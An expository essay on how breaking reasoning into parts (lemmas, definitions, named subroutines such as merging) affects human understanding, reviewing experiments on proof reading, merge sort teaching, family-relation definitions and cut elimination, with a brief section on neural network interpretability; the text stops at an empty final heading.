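# Breaking complex reasoning into simpler steps: when it lets people understand an argument, an algorithm or a neural network

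## What it means to break reasoning into simpler steps

People often explain something complicated by dividing it into parts, explaining each part, and saying how the parts fit together. A lecturer splits a long proof into shorter results, and a programmer splits a program into functions, named pieces of code that each do one job. Such a division, together with a statement of how the parts combine, is called a decomposition. Researchers now try to decompose artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, although nobody designed their inner parts. This practice raises the old question of whether a person who can follow every step of an argument understands the argument.

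Many mathematicians have doubted that checking each step of a proof is enough to understand it. *Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) quotes two well-known statements of this doubt. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people who study a proof want to know why its steps come in one order rather than another, and that until they do, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, wrote in 1950 that a reader who has only verified a proof line by line, without asking what ideas led to it, has not really understood it.

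A small example from Hamami and Morris illustrates their point. It proves that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, it equals 2k for some whole number k, so n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. If n is odd, it equals 2k + 1, so n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is also even. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check both cases without knowing whether the 3 matters. It does, since n² + 4n is 5 when n is 1. Another argument shows why the 3 matters. The expression equals n(n + 3), and because n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, one of them is always even. The same argument works with any other odd number in place of 3.

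### Definitions, lemmas and interfaces

A cook wants to convince a guest who cannot eat gluten that the lasagne is safe. The cook first defines "gluten-free" food as food that contains no wheat, barley or rye. This is an intermediate definition, a named concept that lets later steps use the name instead of repeating the content. The cook then shows that the white sauce is gluten-free, because it contains only milk, butter, cornflour and salt, none of which comes from those grains. This result is a lemma, an intermediate result that one proves once and then uses as a single step in a longer proof. The rest of the argument is short. The sauce is gluten-free, the pasta contains only rice, the filling is meat and tomatoes, and a dish is gluten-free if everything in it is. The cook can reuse the lemma for another dish made with the same sauce, such as a moussaka.

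Whoever assembles the lasagne needs to know that the sauce is gluten-free and that a litre covers the dish, but not how the sauce was thickened. A part's interface is what someone must know to use the part, as opposed to how it works inside. An interface is more useful for some questions than for others. If a second guest cannot digest milk, knowing that the sauce is gluten-free doesn't help, and somebody has to check the ingredients.

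Some pieces of work have no convenient interface with the rest of the problem. *Factored Cognition*, a series of essays on splitting hard problems into easier ones, distinguishes "a subproblem" from "a part of a large problem". One way to draw this distinction is by the length of the solution, where "solution" means only what is needed to solve the rest of the problem. A chess player looking for the best move may think for an hour and learn a great deal about the position. All of it bears on her choice, but she could not pass it on in a sentence. If she instead asks how good it would be to move her bishop to a particular square, and finds that the move loses, she can use that result without recalling the analysis behind it. Her question about the bishop is a subproblem because its solution is short. On this view, a good decomposition hides a lot of complexity behind short solutions.

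A 900,000-line program is far more than 18,000 times as hard to write as a 50-line program, because each new line has to work with so many others. If three teams each write a third, and agree in advance on what will pass between their parts, each team's job is only a little harder than writing a 300,000-line program. Real projects seldom divide so cleanly, and part of the work is deciding where to divide them.

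A good decomposition can have long intermediate results. To compare the stock of two warehouses item by item, the natural plan is to list the stock of each and then compare the lists. Both lists are long, but the plan is sensible because comparing them is so simple. It is therefore probably better to judge a decomposition by the total effort it takes, including the effort of stating each subproblem and using its answer, than by shortness alone.

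### The limits of working memory

Breaking reasoning into steps matters partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), by the psychologist George Miller, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and then repeated it. They managed about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), seven or eight decimal digits, or about five one-syllable English words. A word picked at random from a large vocabulary carries roughly three times as much information as a decimal digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have recalled only two or three words. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each contains. He called these items chunks, meaning groups that a person holds in working memory as one item. For example, five words contain about fifteen speech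 sounds, but a listener remembers them as five chunks.

People can get round the limit on how many chunks they can remember by making each chunk bigger. The simplest method, according to Miller, is to group the items, give the group a new name, and remember the name. The string 101000100111001110 is too long for people to repeat after one hearing, but someone who splits it into threes and replaces each group with its value as a binary number has only 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6 to remember. In an experiment Miller described, Sidney Smith taught such schemes to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. Their spans grew, but by less than expected from the group sizes. Smith then drilled himself for much longer and reached about forty binary digits. Miller attributed the twenty people's shortfall to losing part of one group while still working out the name of the one before. Something similar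 presumably happens to a reader who has to stop and unpack a definition from a page ago.

Miller himself suspected that the recurrence of seven in different experiments was a coincidence. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed the evidence and estimated that people can hold three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan argued that ordinary memory tests give higher figures because people group and rehearse the items, so he relied on experiments that prevent this. He also defined a chunk more precisely, as a set of items that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. Most people see twelve separate items in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

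Psychologists still disagree about the limit of short-term memory. Some think that short-term memory fades with time and has no fixed number of places, while others think that each kind of material has its own limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes the definition and measurement of the limit as matters of debate. The measured limit also depends on the test. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* recounts experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. When strict scoring required the exact order, the limit was about eight words, and learning them in pairs did not help. The difference between four and seven hardly matters for a long argument, because thirty facts that all bear on one another are too many on either estimate, and a person can only work with a few named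 pieces at a time.

*Cognitive Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the psychology of learning, cites some direct evidence that the names help. In one experiment, learners who saw a label for each stage of a procedure were better at putting jumbled lines of code in order. The chapter attributes this to labels helping learners tell what is general in a solution from what is specific to the problem.

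### Four senses of understanding

People who say they understand a result can mean at least four things, which can be illustrated with the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. One person accepts the claim because a reliable textbook states it. Another has checked each step and knows that the algebra is right and that the two cases cover every whole number. A third can predict what happens in new cases. After trying a few dozen examples, she correctly expects n² + 5n always to be even and n² + 6n sometimes to be odd, though she can't say why. A fourth can explain why the result holds and can therefore use the idea again. He sees that if two whole numbers are an odd distance apart, one of them must be even, so he knows at once that (n + 1)(n + 4) is even too.

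One of these can occur without another. A mathematician may see why a theorem ought to be true but miss a false step in its proof, and a computer can check a proof that no reader can explain.

Explaining is the hardest of the four to define. Hamami and Morris propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan. They picture the plan as a tree whose root is the aim of proving the theorem. Each aim branches into smaller aims until only single inferences remain. The reader has to recover this tree and, at each branching, find her own reasoning from the larger aim to the smaller ones, neither of which is needed to check the proof.

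Hamami and Morris test the idea on a proof by James McKay about groups. A group is a set whose elements one can multiply together, with an element 1 that changes nothing and an inverse for every element. McKay proves that if a prime number p divides the number of elements n in a group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. He considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1, and counts them in two ways. First, there are nᵖ⁻¹ lists, because the first p − 1 elements can be anything and they determine the last. Second, moving the first element of a list to the end leaves the product at 1, so he groups lists into families, where repeating this move turns any list in a family into the others. A list that repeats a single element x never changes, and each such list corresponds to a solution of xᵖ = 1. Every other list belongs to a family of exactly p lists, so nᵖ⁻¹ is the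 number of solutions plus a multiple of p. Since p divides nᵖ⁻¹, it also divides the number of solutions.

A student of algebra can verify all of that and still wonder why anybody would think of those lists. The answer comes from the group's multiplication table in the simplest case, p = 2. Each row of the table contains exactly one 1. Away from the diagonal the 1s come in pairs, because if ab = 1 then ba = 1. The 1s on the diagonal mark the solutions of x² = 1, and there must be an even number of them because the number of rows is even. McKay's lists generalize the pairs in the table to larger p. Seeing this helps the reader understand how to arrive at the proof, though it doesn't make the proof more certain.

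Education researchers have tried to measure such differences. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues argued in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (2012) that a test should cover the meaning and logic of single statements, as well as the proof's main ideas, components, methods and relation to examples. Several of the same researchers then studied a popular way of breaking up proofs, suggested by Uri Leron in 1983, which puts a summary of the main ideas at the top and the details in levels below. For *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues recruited 300 mathematics students from leading American departments and gave each of them one of two proofs, written either in levels or in the usual order.

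For the proof with familiar methods, 76% of the students who read it in levels could pick out a good summary, compared with 63% of those who read it straight through. For the proof with unfamiliar methods, the gain was smaller and may have been due to chance. On that proof, only 63% of the students who read it in levels could apply the argument to a specific example, compared with 91% of those who read it straight through. Reading in levels brought no measurable benefit on questions about why a step held or how the idea might transfer. The students' ratings of their own understanding barely reflected these differences. About half of each group said that they fully understood the unfamiliar proof, and nearly three quarters of each group said so of the familiar one.

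The test was short, the students had hardly seen the format before, and some reviewers thought the levels of the unfamiliar proof needlessly complex, so the result does not count heavily against Leron. The interviews that Fuller and colleagues held beforehand are perhaps more informative. Most students complained of having to jump around. One described reaching a step that relied on claim 2b, forgetting what 2b was, and going back to reread it. Although the proof was divided into labelled parts, the label did not let this student follow the later step without returning to the details of the claim.

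### Neural networks

The author of a proof chooses its definitions and lemmas. In a neural network nobody does.

A neural network is a long calculation. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero, to get the neuron's activation. With weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 2 give a sum of 4 and an activation of 4, while inputs 1 and 5 give a sum of −3, which the rule replaces with 0. Engineers arrange neurons in layers. The first layer works on the input, which may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or numbers that stand for words. Later layers work on the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each possible next word.

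Engineers decide how many layers a neural network has and how they connect, but training sets the weights. The weights start out roughly random. A program then runs the network on many examples, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody specifies what the activation of a neuron in the middle should stand for. Some neurons may come to respond to wheels even though no engineer defined "wheel" and none of the weights is labeled with that word.

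Anyone who has the weights can therefore, in principle, check every step of the calculation and still be unable to say why the network gave one answer and not another. This is partly because a large language model has billions of weights. A long proof is also too big to hold in mind, but its definitions and lemmas help readers follow it. A network comes with no such aids, so researchers who study its internals look for substitutes: features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are sets of features or neurons and the connections through which they carry out a computation.

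## Teaching merge sort by teaching merging first

Merge sort is an algorithm for putting a list in order. A teacher can explain it in a few minutes, and its main part, merging, makes sense on its own. This makes it convenient for testing whether learning a part first helps people learn the whole.

Merging combines two sorted lists into one. Each step compares the first items of the two lists and moves the smaller one to the end of a new list. When one list runs out, whatever remains of the other is added to the end of the new list. If the lists are 2, 5 and 1, 4, the first step compares 2 with 1 and moves the 1. The second compares 2 with 4 and moves the 2, and the third compares 5 with 4 and moves the 4. Only the 5 remains, so it goes last, and the new list is 1, 2, 4, 5.

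Merging works because the new list always holds the smallest items from the two old lists, in order. This is trivially true at the start, when the new list is empty. Each old list is in order, so its first item is the smallest it has left, and the smaller of the two first items is the smallest of everything left. That item can't be smaller than anything already in the new list, because each of those items was the smallest one left when it was moved. Adding it to the end therefore keeps the new list in order, and once both old lists are empty, the new list holds everything.

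Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. It sorts each half the same way, and the splitting ends because the halves keep getting shorter and a list of one item is already in order. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 splits into 5, 2 and 4, 1, which split into single items. Merging 5 with 2 takes one comparison and gives 2, 5. Merging 4 with 1 takes another and gives 1, 4. Merging those two lists takes the three comparisons described above, so sorting the whole list takes five.

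Once merging has a name, the learner can forget how the items move and why the result comes out in order. She only needs to remember that merging takes two ordered lists and returns one ordered list of all their items. To work out how fast merge sort is, she also needs to know that merging n items takes at most n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison moves one item and the last item moves without one. Sorting eight items takes four merges of two items, two merges of four and one merge of eight, which is at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 comparisons. Comparing every item with every other would take 28. For a thousand items, merge sort takes at most 8,977 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

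Someone learning merge sort still has to look at how merging works to answer some questions. Suppose a school has a list of pupils in order of first name and sorts it by surname. Whether the Smiths stay in order of first name depends on which item merging moves first when two are equal, and the description above doesn't specify that.

### An experiment with fruit

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether people sort better if they learn merging first. They recruited 124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to arrange pictures of fruit by weight. The participants could not see the weights and could only compare two fruits at a time on a balance scale, so the researchers had a record of every comparison.

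Two of the four groups learned to merge two rows of fruit before they practised sorting a single row, and the other two practised sorting first. In each pair, one group also saw explanations of merging, which showed in words and pictures which fruits to compare and which to move next. The researchers based these explanations on rules that a program had learned from examples. Everyone answered six practice and five test questions on merging, and four practice questions on sorting. Every group finished with a test of eight sorting questions, each with six to ten fruits.

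Nobody taught the participants merge sort. The researchers told them in a note that the two tasks were connected. During sorting practice, participants saw how many comparisons a robot had needed for the same fruits and tried to use fewer. The researchers also chose rows on which merge sort needs fewer comparisons than insertion sort, a common method in which people add items one at a time to a sorted row. The experiment therefore tested whether people who know how to merge can discover merge sort for themselves, which is harder than following an explanation of it.

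The score measured how close each final row was to the correct order, with 1 for a perfect answer. A row of six with the heaviest fruit in third place and the rest in order scored about 0.66. The number of comparisons did not affect the score. The analysis covered the 79 people, about 20 in each group, who scored near the average on a separate reasoning test. Those who had learned merging first sorted better (F = 10.4, p = .001), a difference that chance would seldom produce. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not change the effect of teaching order.

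How recently people had practised sorting could also explain the result. Those who learned merging first went from sorting practice to the sorting test with at most a short rest, while the others had the merging lesson in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to eliminate when studying the order of teaching, but they point to changes in how people sorted, which they think go beyond better or worse recall. An unrelated task as long as the merging lesson, placed before the test for the merging-first groups, would have given everyone a similar delay.

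### Did the learners rediscover merge sort?

Ai and colleagues conclude that learning merging first led novices to rediscover divide-and-conquer strategies, which split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. To find out how each person had sorted the fruit, the researchers wrote 24 sorting programs and looked for one that compared largely the same pairs in a similar order. The programs included merge sort, quick sort and dictionary sort. Quick sort picks one item, divides the rest into those lighter and those heavier than it, and sorts each group separately. Dictionary sort adds items one at a time to a sorted row, starting in the middle to find each item's place, as a reader might look up a word.

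The table gives the percentage of attempts that matched each method, first in sorting practice and then in the test. It leaves out insertion sort, bubble sort and mixtures of methods.

| Group | Merge sort | Quick sort | Dictionary sort | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explanations | 0 → 2.5 | 17.5 → 23.8 | 7.5 → 9.4 | 42.5 → 25.0 |
| Merging first, no explanations | 2.5 → 10.0 | 16.2 → 19.4 | 6.2 → 3.8 | 36.2 → 29.4 |
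| Sorting first, explanations | 3.8 → 2.5 | 22.5 → 24.4 | 5.0 → 13.8 | 41.2 → 35.6 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | 2.6 → 5.3 | 15.8 → 15.8 | 7.9 → 9.9 | 31.6 → 19.7 |

The best evidence for rediscovery is the rise in merge sort in the second row, from 2.5% of attempts in practice (2 of 80) to 10% in the test (16 of 160). Nine of the twenty people in the group made those 16 attempts, so on average each of the nine used something like merge sort on fewer than two of the eight test questions. Using it did not clearly help them, since their merge-like attempts scored 0.87 on average and the group's other attempts 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance.

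Quick sort was more common, but the order of teaching had little effect on how often people used it. People who practised sorting first used it in 22.5% and 15.8% of their practice attempts, before anyone had taught them to merge. In the test, the two groups that saw explanations used it about equally often, whichever task they had learned first.

The significance tests probably make the shifts look larger than they were. They compared how many people used a method at least once in practice with how many did so in the test. The test had twice as many questions, so even someone whose habits hadn't changed would have had more chances to use a given method. In the last group, the number of people who used insertion sort at least once rose from 7 to 18 out of 19, but its share of attempts rose only from 18% to 24%.

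A few people probably did find something like merge sort some of the time, but that can't account for much of the difference in scores between the groups. The paper's wording is more careful in places, where it describes "near-miss" versions of merge sort and says that the analysis cannot show whether participants had the method explicitly in mind. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same research group, is less careful. It summarizes the experiment as one in which explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, but the one clear rise in merge sort came in a group that saw no explanations.

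### When an explanation helps and when it harms

Explaining how to merge did not help people merge. Ai and colleagues account for this with an idea they call the cognitive window. According to this idea, an explanation does harm if learning what it describes requires searching through too many possible rules, and it brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly.

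The idea comes from an earlier study. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tried to teach noughts and crosses in three trials and found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised it as a game in which players took turns claiming territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins corresponded exactly to the lines of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

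A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into explanations. The rules relied on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player can win in two moves by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. A player can win in three moves by making a move that leaves them with exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and still able to win in two moves after the block.

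The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose initial play was neither very good nor very bad. Half of them saw the explanations, and the other half saw only which moves were right. The explanations made no difference when a player could win in one move. They improved play when a win took two moves (p = .028) and made it worse when a win took three (p = .005). The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding builds up from parts, because the rule for three moves contains the rule for two, whose explanation had helped.

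The cognitive window fits this pattern. Anyone can see a win in one move, so a rule for finding it saves no work. For a win in two, people can count pairs instead of imagining each of the opponent's replies. Ai and colleagues estimate the work by adding up the symbols a program handles when applying a rule. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single legal move takes 34. By this measure, rules that use pairs take less work than rules without them for wins in two or three moves, but not for wins in one.

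The rule for three moves saves work too, so the harm must come from the difficulty of learning it. Here the researchers propose a bound on the number of candidate sets of rules that a group of people can search:

B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In this formula, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of concepts available, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can take in. Writing a rule means choosing a template and filling up to 1 + j places with concepts, one for the conclusion and one for each condition. That gives m × p¹⁺ʲ possibilities for one rule, and this number is raised to the power n for n rules. The game had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per rule. The bound is therefore 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 if people can take in two rules, and 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million, if they can take in four.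 Spelling out in full how to win in three moves takes seven rules, which raises the bound to about 34 billion candidates.

The formula looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Ai and colleagues chose n = 2 for the online participants and n = 4 for a small group of students after seeing how much of the three-move strategy people managed to describe in writing, so the bound summarizes the experiment's result rather than predicting it. The bound also assumes that learners search blindly through possible rules, but these learners were shown the right rule. The less precise conclusion, that an explanation can be too long to absorb and can then leave people worse off than practice alone, does not depend on the formula.

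The program's rule for merging used no more background knowledge than the task requires, so the researchers expected that following it would take as much mental effort as merging without help. They predicted no benefit and found none, though with about 20 people in each group they could easily have missed a small one.

They explain the advantage of learning merging first in a similar way. Without merging, their program had six concepts to choose from and needed five rules to define sorting. After learning merging, it had eight concepts but needed only three rules. A rough measure of the search is the number of concepts raised to the power of the number of rules, which falls from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 8³ = 512. The shorter definition shrinks the search more than the extra concepts enlarge it.

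### Other studies of teaching order

This saving is real for a program that learns by searching. Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026), in *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, taught a program in an order modelled on primary school. It first learned the sequence of numbers, then how to move one unit from one number to another, which turns the pair 2, 3 into 3, 2. Addition repeats that step until the second number is zero, so 3, 2 becomes 4, 1 and then 5, 0. The program could use each concept to define the next, so it did not have to discover addition from scratch.

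*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* defines a valid teaching order as one that respects prerequisites, so that each new concept is within reach of what the learner already knows. Merging is a prerequisite for merge sort, but not for sorting fruit, which most people can do by some method. The groups that sorted first could therefore attempt the task without having learned to merge, and it isn't obvious in advance how much worse they should have done.

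*Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (2025) reports that people learned a perceptual task better when it gradually got harder than when its difficulty stayed fixed or varied at random. This supports starting with easy cases more than starting with components, because an easier version of a task is not one of its parts.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, studied how people find the parts when nobody points them out. Each of 295 learners saw necklaces of ten orange and green beads, one for each imaginary village, and tried to work out which three short patterns each village liked. If the colours are written as 0 and 1, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain the patterns 000, 11 and 001. The first is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns, and the second with 46. Learners recovered the patterns better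 from simpler necklaces, and best from necklaces that other people had made to teach the patterns. A teacher who wants students to notice a reusable part should probably show it first in an example that contains little else.

The 2025 study by Ai and colleagues taught the parts of a strategy in one fixed order. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. They practised working out which components powered only one bulb, then dividing the possible faults into two groups, then choosing the test that divided them most evenly. The 144 people in the analysis then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy helps with all three.

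Some of them had explanations written by language models from early 2025, some had short explanations by experts, and some had none. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of question. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' longer ones did not, even though language models acting as judges had rated the longer ones more highly. The analysis of this subgroup was exploratory and needs repeating, but like the game study, it suggests that an explanation can contain too much.

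A more direct test of teaching order would keep the material the same and change only how early people meet the reusable parts. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) proposes such a test, based on the theory that people learn sequences by building a library of reusable pieces. If so, people who meet the basic pieces early should learn later sequences more efficiently than people who meet the same material in a less helpful order.

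## Naming an intermediate concept: what it saves and what it costs the reader

Merging two lists takes many steps, so naming the operation saves a lot of repetition. The saving is easy to count with family relations. Suppose a computer is given only who is whose father and who is whose mother, and its rules can join conditions with "and" but not "or". Defining "grandparent" then takes four rules, for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. "Great-grandparent" takes eight, because each of the three links can be a father or a mother. An ancestor n generations back takes 2ⁿ rules, so ten generations take 1,024 rules with ten conditions each.

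Defining "parent" takes two rules: a father is a parent, and a mother is a parent. A single rule can then define an ancestor n generations back by a chain of n parents. For ten generations, the whole definition has three rules and 12 conditions, compared with 10,240 conditions without "parent".

Names can be defined using other names. A grandparent is a parent's parent, a grandparent's grandparent is four generations back, and each further definition doubles the distance. Ten such definitions, counting grandparent as the first, reach back 1,024 generations. Defining that relation using only "father" and "mother" would take 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits.

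Part of the saving comes from not allowing "or" in a rule. If "or" is allowed, an ancestor ten generations back can be defined by a chain of ten "father or mother" links. That takes 20 conditions, compared with 12 when "parent" is defined separately. Even then, defining names in terms of other names saves many conditions. An ancestor 1,024 generations back takes 2,048 conditions without names and 22 with them.

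### Proofs without lemmas

Lemmas can shorten proofs in the same way. Using a lemma, which logicians call a cut, means proving A and then using A to prove B. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in his system of logic into one without cuts, so in principle lemmas are unnecessary. But according to the logician Carbone, removing them usually produces a much larger proof with a simpler structure, built from many copies of the same pieces.

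A ladder shows how much lemmas can shorten a proof. Suppose that a climber can reach rung 0, and that from any rung she can reach the next. Without lemmas, proving that she can reach rung 1,048,576 means applying the second assumption 1,048,576 times. A much shorter proof starts by applying that assumption twice to show that from any rung she can climb two more. Using this lemma twice proves that she can climb four more, and using the new lemma twice proves that she can climb eight. The twentieth lemma takes her up 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rungs, and the proof of each lemma has only two steps.

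A new definition saves far more. Call a number n "good" if the climber can get from any rung to the one 2ⁿ higher. Zero is good because 2⁰ is 1. If n is good, then n + 1 is good, because climbing 2ⁿ rungs twice means climbing 2ⁿ⁺¹. The good numbers therefore form a ladder of their own, and the same twenty lemmas show that 2²⁰ is good. So the climber can reach rung 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Another definition built on "good" would add another exponent.

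*Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022) reproduces a discussion among logicians in which Harvey Friedman gave an example of how much lemmas can shorten a proof. The proof reaches a stack of eight 2s, each the exponent of the one before. Friedman estimated that it takes about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text, and that a version without lemmas would not fit into the solar system.

Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov proved general results of this kind around 1980. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, limits how large a proof of size n can become when its lemmas are removed. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, showed that the height of the tower can nearly equal the depth of the formulas in the original proof, meaning how many layers of "and", "if" or "every"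 are nested inside one another. This fits the ladder, where each new definition wraps the previous one in another layer and adds another exponent. The growth is milder in propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "not", but some proofs without lemmas must still be exponentially longer, according to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*.

Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, applied this to how people should reason in logic by comparing two textbook methods. In the method of trees, one assumes the premises, denies the conclusion, and breaks sentences into their parts until each branch of the tree contains a contradiction. Each new line comes from taking apart an earlier one, so there is no place for a lemma, an intermediate result that is proved and then used. Natural deduction allows lemmas. Both methods can establish any valid inference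 of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" applied to individual things. But Boolos gave a valid inference that has a short derivation in natural deduction, and showed that any derivation without cuts (steps that use lemmas) is unimaginably long. He concluded that the great advantage of natural deduction is its use of lemmas, more than its resemblance to ordinary reasoning.

Three years later he published a more extreme example, "A Curious Inference". It starts from a ladder whose lowest rung is 1, together with a function f that three equations define:

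f(n, 1) = 2
f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The conclusion is that the climber can reach rung f(5, 5). The equations make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to a stack of x 2s. The value of f(4, 4) is already a stack of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that a first-order proof without cuts takes about f(5, 5) steps, and that first-order lemmas would not fix this. The lemma that would help has to refer to properties in general, which first-order logic can't express.

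Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, which can make statements about all properties of numbers. The central idea is to call a number "natural" if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from a number to the next. One can then prove that f(n, x) is natural whenever n and x are. Since 5 is natural, so is f(5, 5). Being a rung that the climber can reach is one such property, so the climber can reach rung f(5, 5). The hard part is thinking of the definition. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), automated provers of the time found a short proof once people had supplied suitable definitions, but could not invent them.

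Few lemmas save nearly this much. *Studying proof data with proof theory* also examines mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 74% of the cuts there are linear, meaning that the proof uses the lemma once. Such a lemma organizes a proof without shortening it, so if it is worth having, that is probably because it helps people read or write the proof.

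### Do readers understand more with an extra concept?

The research group behind the fruit experiment had already tested whether defining "parent" helps people. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) showed definitions of four family relations to 78 cognitive science students. The definitions were in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are rules like the ones above, and all the students had taken a course in it. Each relation was named p, so the students had to work out what it meant. They answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob, and proposed a meaningful name for it.

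Each student saw two of the definitions with an extra concept, p1, which meant "parent", and two without it. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw q1, q2 and pairs of letters instead. Some had to propose a name for p before answering the questions, and the rest afterwards.

The table shows how many symbols each definition contains, counting every occurrence of a relation or a variable. It also gives the average score out of seven for students who named the relation correctly and for those who gave a wrong name.

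| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Score, correct name | Score, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The extra concept did little to improve scores. It helped most on great-grandparent, where it cuts the definition to a quarter of its length. Even there, the researchers report a gain only among students who saw meaningless names and did not have to name the relation first. That gain was about 1.6 points and could be due to chance (p = .09).

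The comparison for grandfather may not have been fair. In the rules printed in the paper, the version with p1 defines a parent of someone's father, which includes Matilda, a grandmother. If the students saw these rules, the two versions described different relations. That might also be one reason only 28 of the 78 students named this relation correctly, compared with 50 for grandparent.

### Does finding a name cause understanding?

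Students who found the right name scored higher on all four relations. The gap was widest for ancestor, which is defined in terms of itself (an ancestor is a parent or a parent's ancestor). Students who named ancestor wrongly averaged 3.08 correct answers, about what they would get by guessing on five true-or-false questions and two four-choice questions.

Perhaps the name itself helped, because a student who realizes that p means "ancestor" can answer from the family tree and ignore the rules. But understanding the rules would make both the name and the answers easier to find, even if the name itself didn't help. Muggleton and colleagues expected students to do better if they had to think of a name before answering, and in general they did not. This is only a partial test, but it suggests that understanding the rules explains most of the gap.

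The test is not conclusive, because students who look for a name may find none, or a wrong one that misleads them. Students who did not have to look may have thought of a name anyway. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes, and some of them wrote meaningful names next to the symbols before answering, although nobody had told them to.

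The evidence that familiar words help is stronger, because the researchers decided who saw them. Seeing "father" and "mother" instead of q1 and q2 raised scores by an estimated 1.55 points for grandfather (p = .03) and 1.12 for great-grandparent (p = .07). Readers already know a good deal about fathers, for instance that nobody is their own grandfather, but the label p1 gives them no such knowledge. The experiment therefore tested an extra concept with an unhelpful name, and "parent" might have worked better.

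In a second experiment, with 43 students, the researchers removed the family words and disguised "grandparent" as chemistry. The students saw a list of substances and of two kinds of reaction, q1 and q2, that turn one substance into another. A pair of substances counted as "exothermic" if two reactions in a row led from the first to the second. The word didn't help, because real exothermic reactions are defined by releasing heat, however many steps they take.

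Of these students, 22 first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 got an average of 1.76 questions out of seven right. They then saw four rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same kind of examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 could be due to chance.

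People can evidently use a definition they could not have found themselves. But Metagol's four rules contained no intermediate concept, so the improvement doesn't show that such concepts help. Defining a "step" as either kind of reaction would have replaced the four rules with one, plus two to define "step". Testing another group with that version would have shown whether an extra concept helps when readers can't rely on what they know about families.

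### Names that slowed readers down

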